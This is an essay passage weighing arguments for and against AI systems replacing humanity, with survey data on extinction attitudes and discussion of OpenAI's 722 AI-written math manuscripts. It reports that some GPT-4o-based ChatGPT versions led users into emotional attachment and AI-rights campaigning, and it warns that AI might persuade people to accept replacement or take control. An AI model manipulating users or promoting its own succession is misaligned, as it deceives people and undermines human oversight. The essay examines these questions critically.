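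Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has publicly rejected replacement. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* shows that he was talking about jobs, so his later statements are more relevant to succession. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* in June that powerful systems must remain subject to human control and that people should decide what is worth doing. In September, Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quoted Altman as calling it "unacceptable" for humanity to lose control of the future to AI.

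Torres doubts Altman's sincerity. In a 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. But even then he preferred merging, which is not what Shiller proposes. Whether a merger would amount to replacement depends on how far it went. A person with a brain implant is still plainly human. Altman once said he would love to upload his mind to a computer. If everyone did that, our biological species might end, even if each person believed they had survived.

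OpenAI's plan also includes an AI system that increasingly automates AI research, which stretches the meaning of "tool". If Sutton is right that power flows to the most intelligent agents, it will flow to them even if their builders meant to keep control.

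## What would be lost if humanity were replaced?

Suppose Shiller is right about the engineering, and artificial minds one day live happier lives than any human being has. Their happiness would be a reason to let them take our place, but the world might still lose something that their happiness didn't make up for.

### Working for people who don't exist yet

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would stop seeing the point of what they do. A cancer researcher whose treatment is decades away would have little reason to continue working on it, and people might also lose interest in writing novels or reforming institutions.

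Scheffler borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which every human being becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but he still expects widespread despair. He points out that everyone alive today will die, and that people live with this knowledge quite calmly. He concludes that in some respects the existence of later people, whom we will never meet, matters more to us than our own survival.

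If that is right, it undermines Shiller's premise that humanity could die out in comfort, because the last generations might have everything they needed except a sense of purpose. But Scheffler is predicting how people would feel, and he could be wrong. The philosopher Susan Wolf, in a commentary in the same book, questioned whether the despair would be justified. Everyone who has thought about it knows that humanity will end one day, yet they still care about their work. People in an infertile world could also look after one another, which seems worth doing whether or not anyone comes after them.

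Even if Scheffler's prediction is correct, the despair would affect only the last few generations of humans. Someone who expects their successors to flourish for millions of years could consider it a serious but temporary harm.

### Valuing humanity for its own sake

People want humanity to survive for different reasons. Some think that every happy life makes the world better, so a long human future is good because it contains so many happy lives. Others value humanity itself, as people value a language or the tiger as a species. The philosopher Johann Frick defends the second view in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He thinks humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it brings about.

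The first view seems to imply that couples should keep having children as long as the children would be happy. Frick's view does not, because humanity survives as surely with one billion people as with ten billion. The two views also differ over replacement. If all that matters is the number of happy lives, there is no reason to prefer human beings to artificial minds that would be happier and more numerous. Someone who values humanity itself has a reason, just as a person who loves Welsh has a reason to regret its extinction even if every Welsh speaker switches to a richer language.

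It is less clear what gives humanity its final value. If the source is our capacity for reasoning, love and art, then artificial minds with the same capacities would presumably have the same kind of value. If the source is being this particular species, with this particular past, then replacement would destroy that value, but the loss might not be a decisive reason against replacement. Most people would be sorry to see the last tiger die, but hardly any would let a million people die to prevent it. Frick's view therefore provides a reason against replacement that doesn't depend on how happy the successors are, but it leaves open how much happiness would outweigh that reason.

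### Does it matter when humanity ends?

James Lenman argues in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that it is hard to find anything bad about extinction as such. Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do, and he asks why it should matter, from a timeless and impersonal point of view, whether this happens later rather than sooner. A later end would allow more people to live, but that is no reason to prefer it if we accept that the number of people doesn't matter. He also rejects the idea that an early end would spoil humanity's story, because he thinks human history has no natural narrative shape.

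Lenman still thinks we have good reasons to care about extinction, but they make sense only from the point of view of a particular generation. We love our children and want them to have lives like ours, and we don't want anyone to suffer the loneliness of being last. These reasons would apply just as strongly to a generation living a million years from now.

Everyone dies, yet it matters a great deal whether someone dies at 20 or at 90, because an early death deprives a person of years she would have had. That comparison is a weak reply to Lenman, because nobody is there to be deprived of the centuries after humanity ends. The more important disagreement is over his assumption that the number of people doesn't matter. Someone who thinks happy lives make the world better will reject that assumption, but this doesn't help much against replacement, because the same person should be delighted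 by successors who could have more happy lives. An opponent of replacement has to say either that humanity in particular is valuable, as Frick does, or that our ties to our own descendants give us enough reason to oppose it, as Lenman does.

In *If artificial superintelligence were to cause our extinction, would that be so bad?* (2025), Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only insofar as the process is bad. Others think the absence of human beings is a further loss, while pro-extinctionists, among whom Torres counts most successionists, think it would be an improvement. Torres concludes that nearly everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, would agree that murdering everyone on Earth would be extremely bad.

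In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply in the same journal, Vilaça (2026) argues that this conclusion is hardly new. He also disputes Torres's claim that bioethicists have not adequately examined the question, citing two Google Scholar searches that returned 259 and 174 results. These counts are weak evidence, since a paper can contain the words "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" without discussing whether extinction is bad. His objection that Torres generalises about transhumanists from two texts by Nick Bostrom is stronger.

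Vilaça is right that few people needed persuading that mass murder is wrong, but Torres's distinction still helps clarify the disagreement over replacement. On almost any view, a superintelligence that killed everyone would do something terrible, however well it lived afterwards. People really disagree only about whether humanity's absence would be bad if it came about peacefully.

### If the successors inherit our culture

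Nobody survives the asteroid in Scheffler's thought experiment, whereas artificial successors might read our books and continue our science. If they did, some human projects would still have a point. A mathematician could hope that later minds would use her theorem, and a historian could hope that they would correct his mistakes. The cancer researcher's work would still lose its purpose, because successors without cells would not get cancer.

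Traditions are harder to pass on to a successor. Jewish families have celebrated Passover for well over two thousand years, and many parents who observe it hope that their grandchildren will too. A successor could know every word of the service and every dispute about its meaning without taking part in the tradition. Artificial minds could perhaps take part in some traditions, such as chess or philosophy, if they cared about them, but it is difficult to see how they could keep a fast or bring up a child in the faith of her great-grandparents.

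Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a formula that could be used to measure how much of us would survive. He suggests that we add up everyone's well-being, *w*, but weight each individual by *c*, the share of our own pattern of memories, traits and relationships that they carry:

S = Σ c × w

When several individuals carry the same piece of the pattern, the formula divides the credit for it among them. Hendrycks designed the formula mainly for AI systems, which people can copy and merge. He extends it to humans in the hope that AI systems that share a history with us would count our well-being as part of their own.

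Suppose a woman wonders what should happen after her death. Artificial minds have learned the culture that makes up 60 percent of her pattern, but only other humans carry the remaining 40 percent, such as family stories. Human lives score 50 and artificial lives score 80. If humanity continues alone, S is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 50. If artificial minds replace humanity, S is 0.6 × 80 = 48, so she should narrowly prefer humanity. If the minds had learned 70 percent of her pattern, S would be 56, and she should prefer replacement. The number of successors makes no difference, because ten billion minds that carry the same culture share the same credit as one billion.

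These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Hendrycks acknowledges that there may be better measures of connectedness. Under the formula, a mind that has memorised a prayer also carries it as much as a person who prays. Still, the formula shows why cultural inheritance could matter so much. Someone who cares about humanity for its ideas and art has less reason to oppose replacement the more of them the successors carry on, but someone who cares about her own family or the human species loses almost as much as before.

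### Successors as an insurance policy

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed successors of this kind, but only as a fallback. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), they consider a future in which a catastrophe such as runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic is about to end humanity. They think it would be better to leave artificial successors that preserve some of what is valuable in us than to leave nothing.

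Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that planning for AI successors accepts extinction too quickly, and that the same effort would be better directed at preventing it. He adds that the plan might fail if the catastrophe were a hostile AI, which could stop anyone from creating the successors. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that successors might be ready in time to resist such an AI, but Erler replies that people who could build a friendly AI able to do that could use it to save humanity instead.

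Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that we can try to prevent extinction and prepare for it at the same time. That is true, but money spent on one is not available for the other. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and a fund could either reduce it to 9 percent or pay for a project to create successors. The project has a one in five chance of working, and a world of successors would be half as valuable as a human one. Prevention then gains 1 percent of the value of a human future. Paying for successors gains 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 1 percent. Prevention is better overall because it might also save billions of living people from dying, but paying for successors isn't absurd, and it would be the only option left if extinction were certain.

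The calculation assumes that a world of successors would have some value, the assumption Erler doubts most. Lavazza and Vilaça's original article seems to allow that the successors might have no conscious experience. Erler grants that such beings might even be us, if a person survives through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires, and if a mind can have these without feeling anything. But he asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sort of sleepwalker, even one who played the piano brilliantly. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, making endless progress in their fields with no one to notice, and it is hard to see much value in such a world.

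In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça largely accept Erler's criticism. They agree that an unconscious "zombie" AI might make an excellent tool but would not preserve the value of human beings. They hope robotic successors would look after the human heritage and create new forms of life that could become conscious. They also suggest hybrids of digital devices and brain organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. The criticism changed their proposal, or at least clarified it, since the proposal now fully works as insurance only if someone finds out how to create consciousness.

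Torres cited Vilaça and Lavazza's original article in a footnote and described what it explores as "digital eugenics". Vilaça rightly objects that he and Lavazza never recommended ending humanity or doing away with biology. Their proposal is a contingency plan in case of extinction, and it would support Shiller only if extinction were unavoidable.

### Consent, and a mistake nobody could undo

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, lists several objections to replacement in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). One is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would probably require force or trickery.

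Even a vote to replace humanity would not solve the problem of consent. If the losing side were allowed to carry on, humanity would not have been replaced, and stopping them would require force. Governments impose many lasting decisions on people who disagree, but those people can usually hope to reverse them at a later election. The lack of consent is therefore a very strong objection to any replacement that someone might actually plan, though it doesn't show that a world without humans would be worse.

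Kulveit also says that we would be betraying our ancestors, who struggled and made sacrifices so that we could exist. This argument is weaker, because many of our ancestors would have been just as horrified to learn that their descendants had abandoned their religion or given women the vote, and few people think those changes were wrong for that reason.

In warning about trickery, he writes that some versions of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, persuaded users to form emotional attachments to them and to campaign for AI rights. They didn't need any special insight into ethics to do this. If more capable systems convinced most people that they should replace humanity, that agreement might show only that the systems were persuasive.

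People would also have to decide whether the successors were conscious, which is harder if the successors inherit our culture. A developer who trains a system on millions of descriptions of grief and joy should expect it to describe both well, whether or not it feels anything. The more of our culture the successors absorbed, the less we could learn from their own reports of their feelings.

If we replaced humanity with successors that turned out not to be conscious, no one would be left to notice or correct the mistake. We could change a decision to wait at any time, so even someone who thinks the successors would probably be conscious has a reason to delay. Kulveit adds that we don't fully understand what we value in human life, so replacement might destroy good things that nobody had thought to preserve. But irreversibility is a reason to put off replacement until we know more, not to reject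 it forever.

Kulveit thinks humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and that any decision about handing over the world should wait until they have. Many bioconservatives oppose enhancement partly because it might lead to replacement, whereas Kulveit wants people to become much smarter partly so that they don't agree to replacement foolishly.

### Why successionist ideas spread

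Most of Kulveit's essay is about why people believe in successionism, not whether it is true. He thinks people who build advanced AI are under several kinds of psychological strain. They know the arguments that their work could be catastrophic, but want to see themselves as good. They are sad that machines may make human achievements irrelevant, and they find extinction unpleasant to think about. They also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

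Ideas that relieve these strains spread more easily than ideas that don't, much as useful mutations do in evolution. Nobody needs to design them, because people recombine ideas they have already heard, such as that humans are cruel, that AI systems are our children, or that progress is inevitable. They then repeat whatever combination makes them feel better. On this account, successionism appeals to AI developers because it lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit adds that AI systems can now spread softer versions of the idea themselves by talking about partnership with humanity or their own moral importance.

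This is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations rather than data, and he doesn't compare AI developers with anyone else. More importantly, explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Shiller tells a similar story about the other side, and believing that AI will kill us all might make a person feel that he alone understands what is going on. Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true for most of the essay, and gives his objections to it separately.

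His account does weaken one kind of evidence for succession, which is any agreement among AI researchers that it would be good. If they would have come to believe this whether or not it was true, an outsider can't infer from their agreement that they know something she doesn't. She would still have to answer Shiller's argument, because a person's motive for believing an argument doesn't affect how good it is.

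One of Kulveit's objections, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that whatever succession is likely to happen would be good. Someone could accept all of Shiller's premises and still think that the minds companies are building today would make terrible heirs.

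### How bad do people think extinction would be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and the third was much greater than that between the first and the second, because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. He predicted that most people would disagree.

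Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his prediction, using a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people instead of a war that kills 99 percent. They first asked participants to rank the three outcomes, and most ranked them as Parfit did. They then asked these participants which difference was greater. Anyone who chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent was treating extinction as uniquely bad. The researchers randomly gave people one of five versions of the story, with 1,251 participants in Britain and 855 in the United States:

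| Version | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors would eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they heard the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the victims, most of whom have already died when 80 percent are dead. More people considered what would happen to the species when the catastrophe harmed zebras or caused infertility without killing anyone, though the American result for infertility could be due to chance. The promise of a utopia had the largest effect. Its effect on Oxford students was similar, raising the share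 from 37 to 77 percent.

In a shorter article with the same title, Schubert (2019) concludes that people's views about extinction may be relatively unstable, because most people haven't thought about it much. That seems right, since a brief reminder of the long term doubled the share in both countries.

The utopia result doesn't show whether people want the future to be good for human beings in particular or would accept a good future without them. A successionist might argue that if people mind extinction more when it prevents a wonderful future, perhaps they would mind it less if artificial minds had that future instead. But the utopia in the story was for humans. The story also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which would not be true if successors inherited them.

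In the same study, 183 Americans were asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Some people outside philosophy evidently share Lenman's assumption that the number of people doesn't matter, but it isn't the general view.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked small samples in the United States and China whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. Between 66 and 70 percent said it would be bad, 6 to 10 percent said it would be good, and the rest, more than a fifth of every sample, said it would be neither. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, but participants tended to think extinction would be bad even without any.

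The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Successors that inherited human culture could preserve much of our progress, and a peaceful extinction would avoid the pain. It is unclear whether people think they could fulfill their duty to future generations by making sure those generations were artificial.

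People can also dislike extinction without treating it as urgent. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when Coleman and colleagues asked another sample to rank eight problems, extinction came sixth on average, behind homelessness and law and order but ahead of car crashes.

### What polls on AI can tell us

Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people regard digital minds, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Its first three rounds, one in 2021 and two in 2023, had 3,500 American respondents in total (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 63 percent of respondents in 2023 supported a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans.

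The survey's wording probably inflates such figures a little. 71 percent of people said yes when asked whether they supported regulation that slows AI down, and 37 percent said yes when asked whether they opposed it. These add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 points came from people's tendency to agree with whatever they are asked. Subtracting 8 points from the 63 percent would still leave a majority for the ban.

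In the same survey, even more people, 71 percent, supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 59 percent opposed uploading human minds to computers. People who dislike the idea of artificial minds taking over evidently don't see merging with them as an attractive alternative. Respondents were also far more hostile to enhancement than the Americans Awad and colleagues asked about testing embryos for low IQ, which suggests that people's reaction depends heavily on the method.

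Support for banning sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023, according to Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* describes the institute's survey of another 2,609 Americans in late 2024, and *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further round in 2025.

Newer polls are mostly about the speed of AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a CBS/YouGov poll from September 2026 in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development, but not stop it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 55 percent called a slowdown a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). About eight in ten said in an AP-NORC poll that it was very or extremely important for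 the government to keep AI under human control (Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In an October poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

No poll on AI regulation measures attitudes to replacement directly. A truck driver may want to slow AI down because he fears for his job, and have no opinion about the far future. Someone who supports a ban on sentient AI may want to protect the AI systems from suffering, and Anthis and colleagues found high levels of moral concern for AI systems' well-being. Even a successionist like Faggella could support a ban if he thought companies were about to build an unworthy successor.

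To find out what people think about replacement itself, researchers would have to describe a future in which nobody dies early, everyone agrees to be replaced, and conscious successors flourish and continue human culture. They would then ask whether this future is worse than one in which humanity survives. They could also remove these assumptions one at a time, as Schubert and colleagues did with their catastrophe scenarios, to see which ones change people's answers.

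## What is greater understanding worth, and do we need better minds to get it?

Many people want better minds, whether enhanced or artificial, for what those minds could understand. Understanding is instrumentally valuable when it helps people get something else, such as a vaccine or a warning that a volcano is about to erupt. It is intrinsically valuable if it makes a life better in itself, as it seems to for someone who learns why the sky is blue and never uses the knowledge. People can get the practical benefits without the understanding. Aspirin relieved patients' headaches for over seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked.

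### What cleverer scientists might achieve

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg make the instrumental case for improving thought in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). They see drugs and genetic selection as continuous with older methods such as schooling, caffeine and writing, and argue that small gains matter because they add up across a population. Part of their evidence is economists' estimates that losing even a few IQ points to lead poisoning costs a society a great deal. They think it plausible that gaining a few points would bring a benefit of similar size. This inference is shaky because lead also damages attention and self-control, which affect what people earn.

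In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), Bostrom imagines a cheap, safe drug that makes each of the world's 10 million scientists 1 percent better at thinking. Nobody would notice the change in any one scientist, but he calculates that science would speed up about as much as if there were 100,000 more scientists. The calculation assumes that discoveries rise in proportion to ability. They might rise faster, if only the most able people can solve some problems, or more slowly, if laboratories mainly lack money and equipment.

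Some of the best evidence that ability matters comes from a long-running American study of children who scored in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning before they were 13. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 of them for more than 25 years. Among those with the same level of degree, the ones with higher childhood scores were more likely to have published scientific papers or obtained patents. This counts against the popular idea that extra ability makes no difference once someone is clever enough.

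Those children may also have had better teachers or richer parents. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) dealt with part of this problem by matching Finnish patents with the IQ tests men take when conscripted. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even when compared with brothers close to them in age.

None of these researchers raised anyone's intelligence, so they can't show what would happen if someone did. The cleverer brother may also have been more curious. New ideas also seem to be getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is a reason to want abler researchers, but it also means that each addition to the world's brainpower may produce less progress than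 the last. Still, a society with more very able people would probably make more discoveries, including some dangerous ones.

### Understanding as part of a good life

Perfectionism is the view that a good life consists in developing certain excellences, whether or not they make a person happy. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka, whose defence of national partiality Pugh and colleagues borrowed, derives these excellences from human nature. Humans have bodies and reason about what is true and what to do, so he values physical achievement, knowledge, and success in pursuing demanding goals.

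Hurka thinks knowledge of a truth is worth more if that truth explains many others. Understanding gravity is worth more than memorising the telephone directory, because gravity explains the tides, the orbits of the planets and why apples fall, while the thousands of truths in the directory explain nothing. Intelligence helps people grasp far-reaching explanations, so perfectionists have a reason to want more of it, with no obvious stopping point.

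But because Hurka's theory starts from human nature, it is hard to apply to changes in that nature. An enhanced woman who reasons as we do, only better, has more of an excellence we already value, but the theory doesn't imply that her life would be better for us if her mind worked in a wholly different way. Perfectionism also seems to imply that less intelligent people have worse lives in one respect, which sounds harsh. It doesn't follow that they matter less or that their lives are worse overall, since someone who doesn't understand gravity can still bring up children well.

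John Stuart Mill thought that happiness was the only thing worth having for its own sake, but that some pleasures were better than others. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who know both would choose. He was confident that such people would not give up the pleasures of the intellect for any amount of bodily pleasure. He discounted the opinion of a fool who disagreed with Socrates about this, because the fool has experienced only one of the two lives.

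On radical enhancement, we are all in the position of Mill's fool, who knows only one side of the comparison. A posthuman who remembered being human might not be a qualified judge either, because, as Mill noticed, people can lose the capacity for a pleasure. He thought many who loved poetry when young became lazy and selfish later because their work and company gave them no chance to exercise their taste, and he didn't count their later preference as evidence against poetry. A posthuman may likewise remember playing cards with her sister but be unable to enjoy it now, because she sees every possible hand at once. By Mill's reasoning, she is no longer qualified to say how good those evenings were, so his test may have no competent judges when the change is very large.

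Bostrom tries to avoid this problem in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). By his definition, a vastly longer healthy life, a vastly greater emotional capacity or a vastly better mind would each be enough to make someone posthuman. He claims only that some ways of being posthuman would be very good, and that it could be very good for us to become posthuman in one of those ways. He describes a gradual change, in which a person first grows healthier and sharper, then finds more in the books and music she loves, and is still enjoying herself at 170.

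Bostrom borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is good for you if you would want it once you were fully acquainted with it. A toddler doesn't want to read *Middlemarch*, but that isn't evidence of the novel's value either way. Bostrom thinks our lack of enthusiasm for posthuman pleasures is no evidence of their value either, because our brains can't acquaint us with them. That seems right, but enhancement may also change a person's values, so her later approval would be weak evidence that it had been good for her. This doesn't defeat Bostrom's claim, which is modest. It would be surprising if evolution had happened to give us the best minds anyone could enjoy having.

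### Agar's case for the human scale

Nicholas Agar, who opposes creating post-persons, also argues that radical enhancement would be bad even for the people who received it. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he distinguishes the external goods an activity produces from the internal goods that exist only within it. A chess player can win prize money, which she could also get elsewhere, but only people who play chess can have the satisfaction of finding a beautiful combination. Agar thinks radical enhancement would bring many external goods but destroy many internal ones, so beyond a certain point more enhancement is worth less to us.

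He thinks we value other people's achievements partly because we can imagine ourselves performing them. An amateur marathon runner knows roughly what an Olympic marathon is like because she runs the same distance, though far less well. She could not imagine the effort of someone who ran it in ten minutes with rebuilt legs and lungs. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports a similar comparison by Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. He said of proofs by AI that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it.

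When the goal is a cure for cancer, nobody minds how it is reached. Agar can accept this, since a cure is an external good. The comparison with mountain climbing also fits an AI system that gives people a finished proof better than it fits an enhanced mathematician. She would still be doing the work herself, and she would presumably look for harder problems once the old ones became easy. Chess masters don't seem to enjoy chess less than beginners do.

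Agar could reply that these would be new goods for a new kind of being, and that the enhanced person would have lost the ones she cared about. Growing up involves a similar loss, and few adults regret that they can't enjoy hide-and-seek as they did at six. But children grow up alongside their friends, while the first radically enhanced person might have nobody to talk to about what she had found.

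He also argues that scientific explanations made by humans leave out a great deal. A physicist may treat a planet as a single point because the full calculation would be unmanageable. Minds that could manage it might simplify in other ways or not at all, and we could not use their explanations. We would benefit from their predictions but would not get the understanding we wanted.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

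The strongest reason to want radically better minds would be that only such minds can understand some things. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp the theory. A dog, for example, can never learn what a mortgage is. McGinn sees no reason to assume that humans, unlike other animals, have no such limits.

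McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We know our experiences by introspection, which doesn't reveal our brain cells, and we know brain cells by observing them, which never reveals an experience, however closely we look. Scientists often introduce concepts for things they can't observe, such as quarks, but they do it to explain what they can observe. McGinn thinks that explaining observations of the brain will only ever require more physical concepts, so we will never understand the link between the brain and consciousness. He believes that this link is perfectly natural, and that a different kind of mind might find it simple.

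The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any other mind can. Any general-purpose computer can run the same programs as any other if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that brains are computers of this kind, and that notebooks and machines can supply extra memory. He concludes that another mind could be faster than ours, but could not understand anything that we never could.

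Deutsch's argument is weak where it moves from running a program to understanding it. A clerk could work through a superintelligence's calculations with a pencil, following every instruction correctly, and still have no idea what they were about. Deutsch also needs to show that people can form whatever concepts they need, which McGinn denies. But McGinn's pessimism rests mostly on a problem that people are still working on, and their failure to solve it so far doesn't prove that nobody can.

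If McGinn is right, choosing embryos for intelligence will not help with closed questions, because a few more IQ points don't give anyone a new way of forming concepts. Only a radically different mind could answer them, and it could not explain the answers to us. If Deutsch is right, no truth requires a posthuman mind to understand it, and enhancement only saves time, though possibly a great deal of it. A mind a million times faster than ours could do in an hour the thinking that would take a human about 114 years without sleep.

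### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

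One claimed result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859, implies that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. OpenAI claims to have proved that there are none with real part greater than 7/8. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported in October that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most famous claims. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who proved this would win an instant Fields Medal (Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*).

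Many of the proofs remain unverified. Some come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. In October, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean versions for 127 of the 372 problems. By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had promised to add more, which may explain the difference.

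The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). It later corrected other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

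A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right, either. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a Lean version with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, anyone who studied the paper to learn why the Lean proof works was studying a different argument.

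### Does it count if nobody understands it?

If all the remaining proofs are correct, people will know that hundreds of statements are true and can use them without following the proofs, as engineers use theorems they have never seen proved. The practical benefits may take a while. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) relays a summary of a claimed faster method for multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up a large share of the world's computing. Nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice.

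The intrinsic benefit looks smaller. By Hurka's standard, a bare "true" or "false" is worth about as little as an entry in the telephone directory, because it explains almost nothing. Twenty-five Fields Medalists had made a similar complaint in September, in a declaration that one of them published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing answers ever faster could destroy the conditions that new ideas depend on. In the past, solving a famous problem was a good sign that someone had found a new insight, which others would then simplify until students could learn it from a textbook.

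Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, says in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, while others want to solve problems mainly to understand, and that neither attitude is wrong. (He discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to its models but has never paid him.) He agrees that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and stumbled on a pattern in the differences between successive powers. When teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better because he had found the pattern himself, a benefit he could not have gained from reading a finished proof, whoever wrote it.

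Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He expects that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what AI produces, and thinks this could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding.

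His example differs from the new proofs because people wrote the classification, so somebody understood each part of it at the time, even if nobody held it all in mind. A machine's proof may have parts that no person has ever understood. This situation is new, but it may be temporary, because people could divide up the reading. If the 722 manuscripts averaged 50 pages, which is a guess, and a careful reader could master a page a day, one person would need 99 years to read them all, while a hundred people could do it in about a year.

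The manuscripts are also poor evidence for McGinn's view that some truths are beyond human understanding. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop. Bad writing would explain these reactions at least as well as ideas beyond human reach would. Each step in a Lean proof also follows from earlier ones by rules that people wrote. Readers lack a view of the whole proof, which a better exposition might provide.

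Perhaps the model already has that view, and its understanding counts even though no human shares it. For Mill and Hurka, though, understanding is good as part of somebody's life. Understanding mathematics may be good for the model if it is conscious. If it isn't, its proofs will be intrinsically valuable only once someone learns from them.

### Enhance people, build machines or improve institutions?

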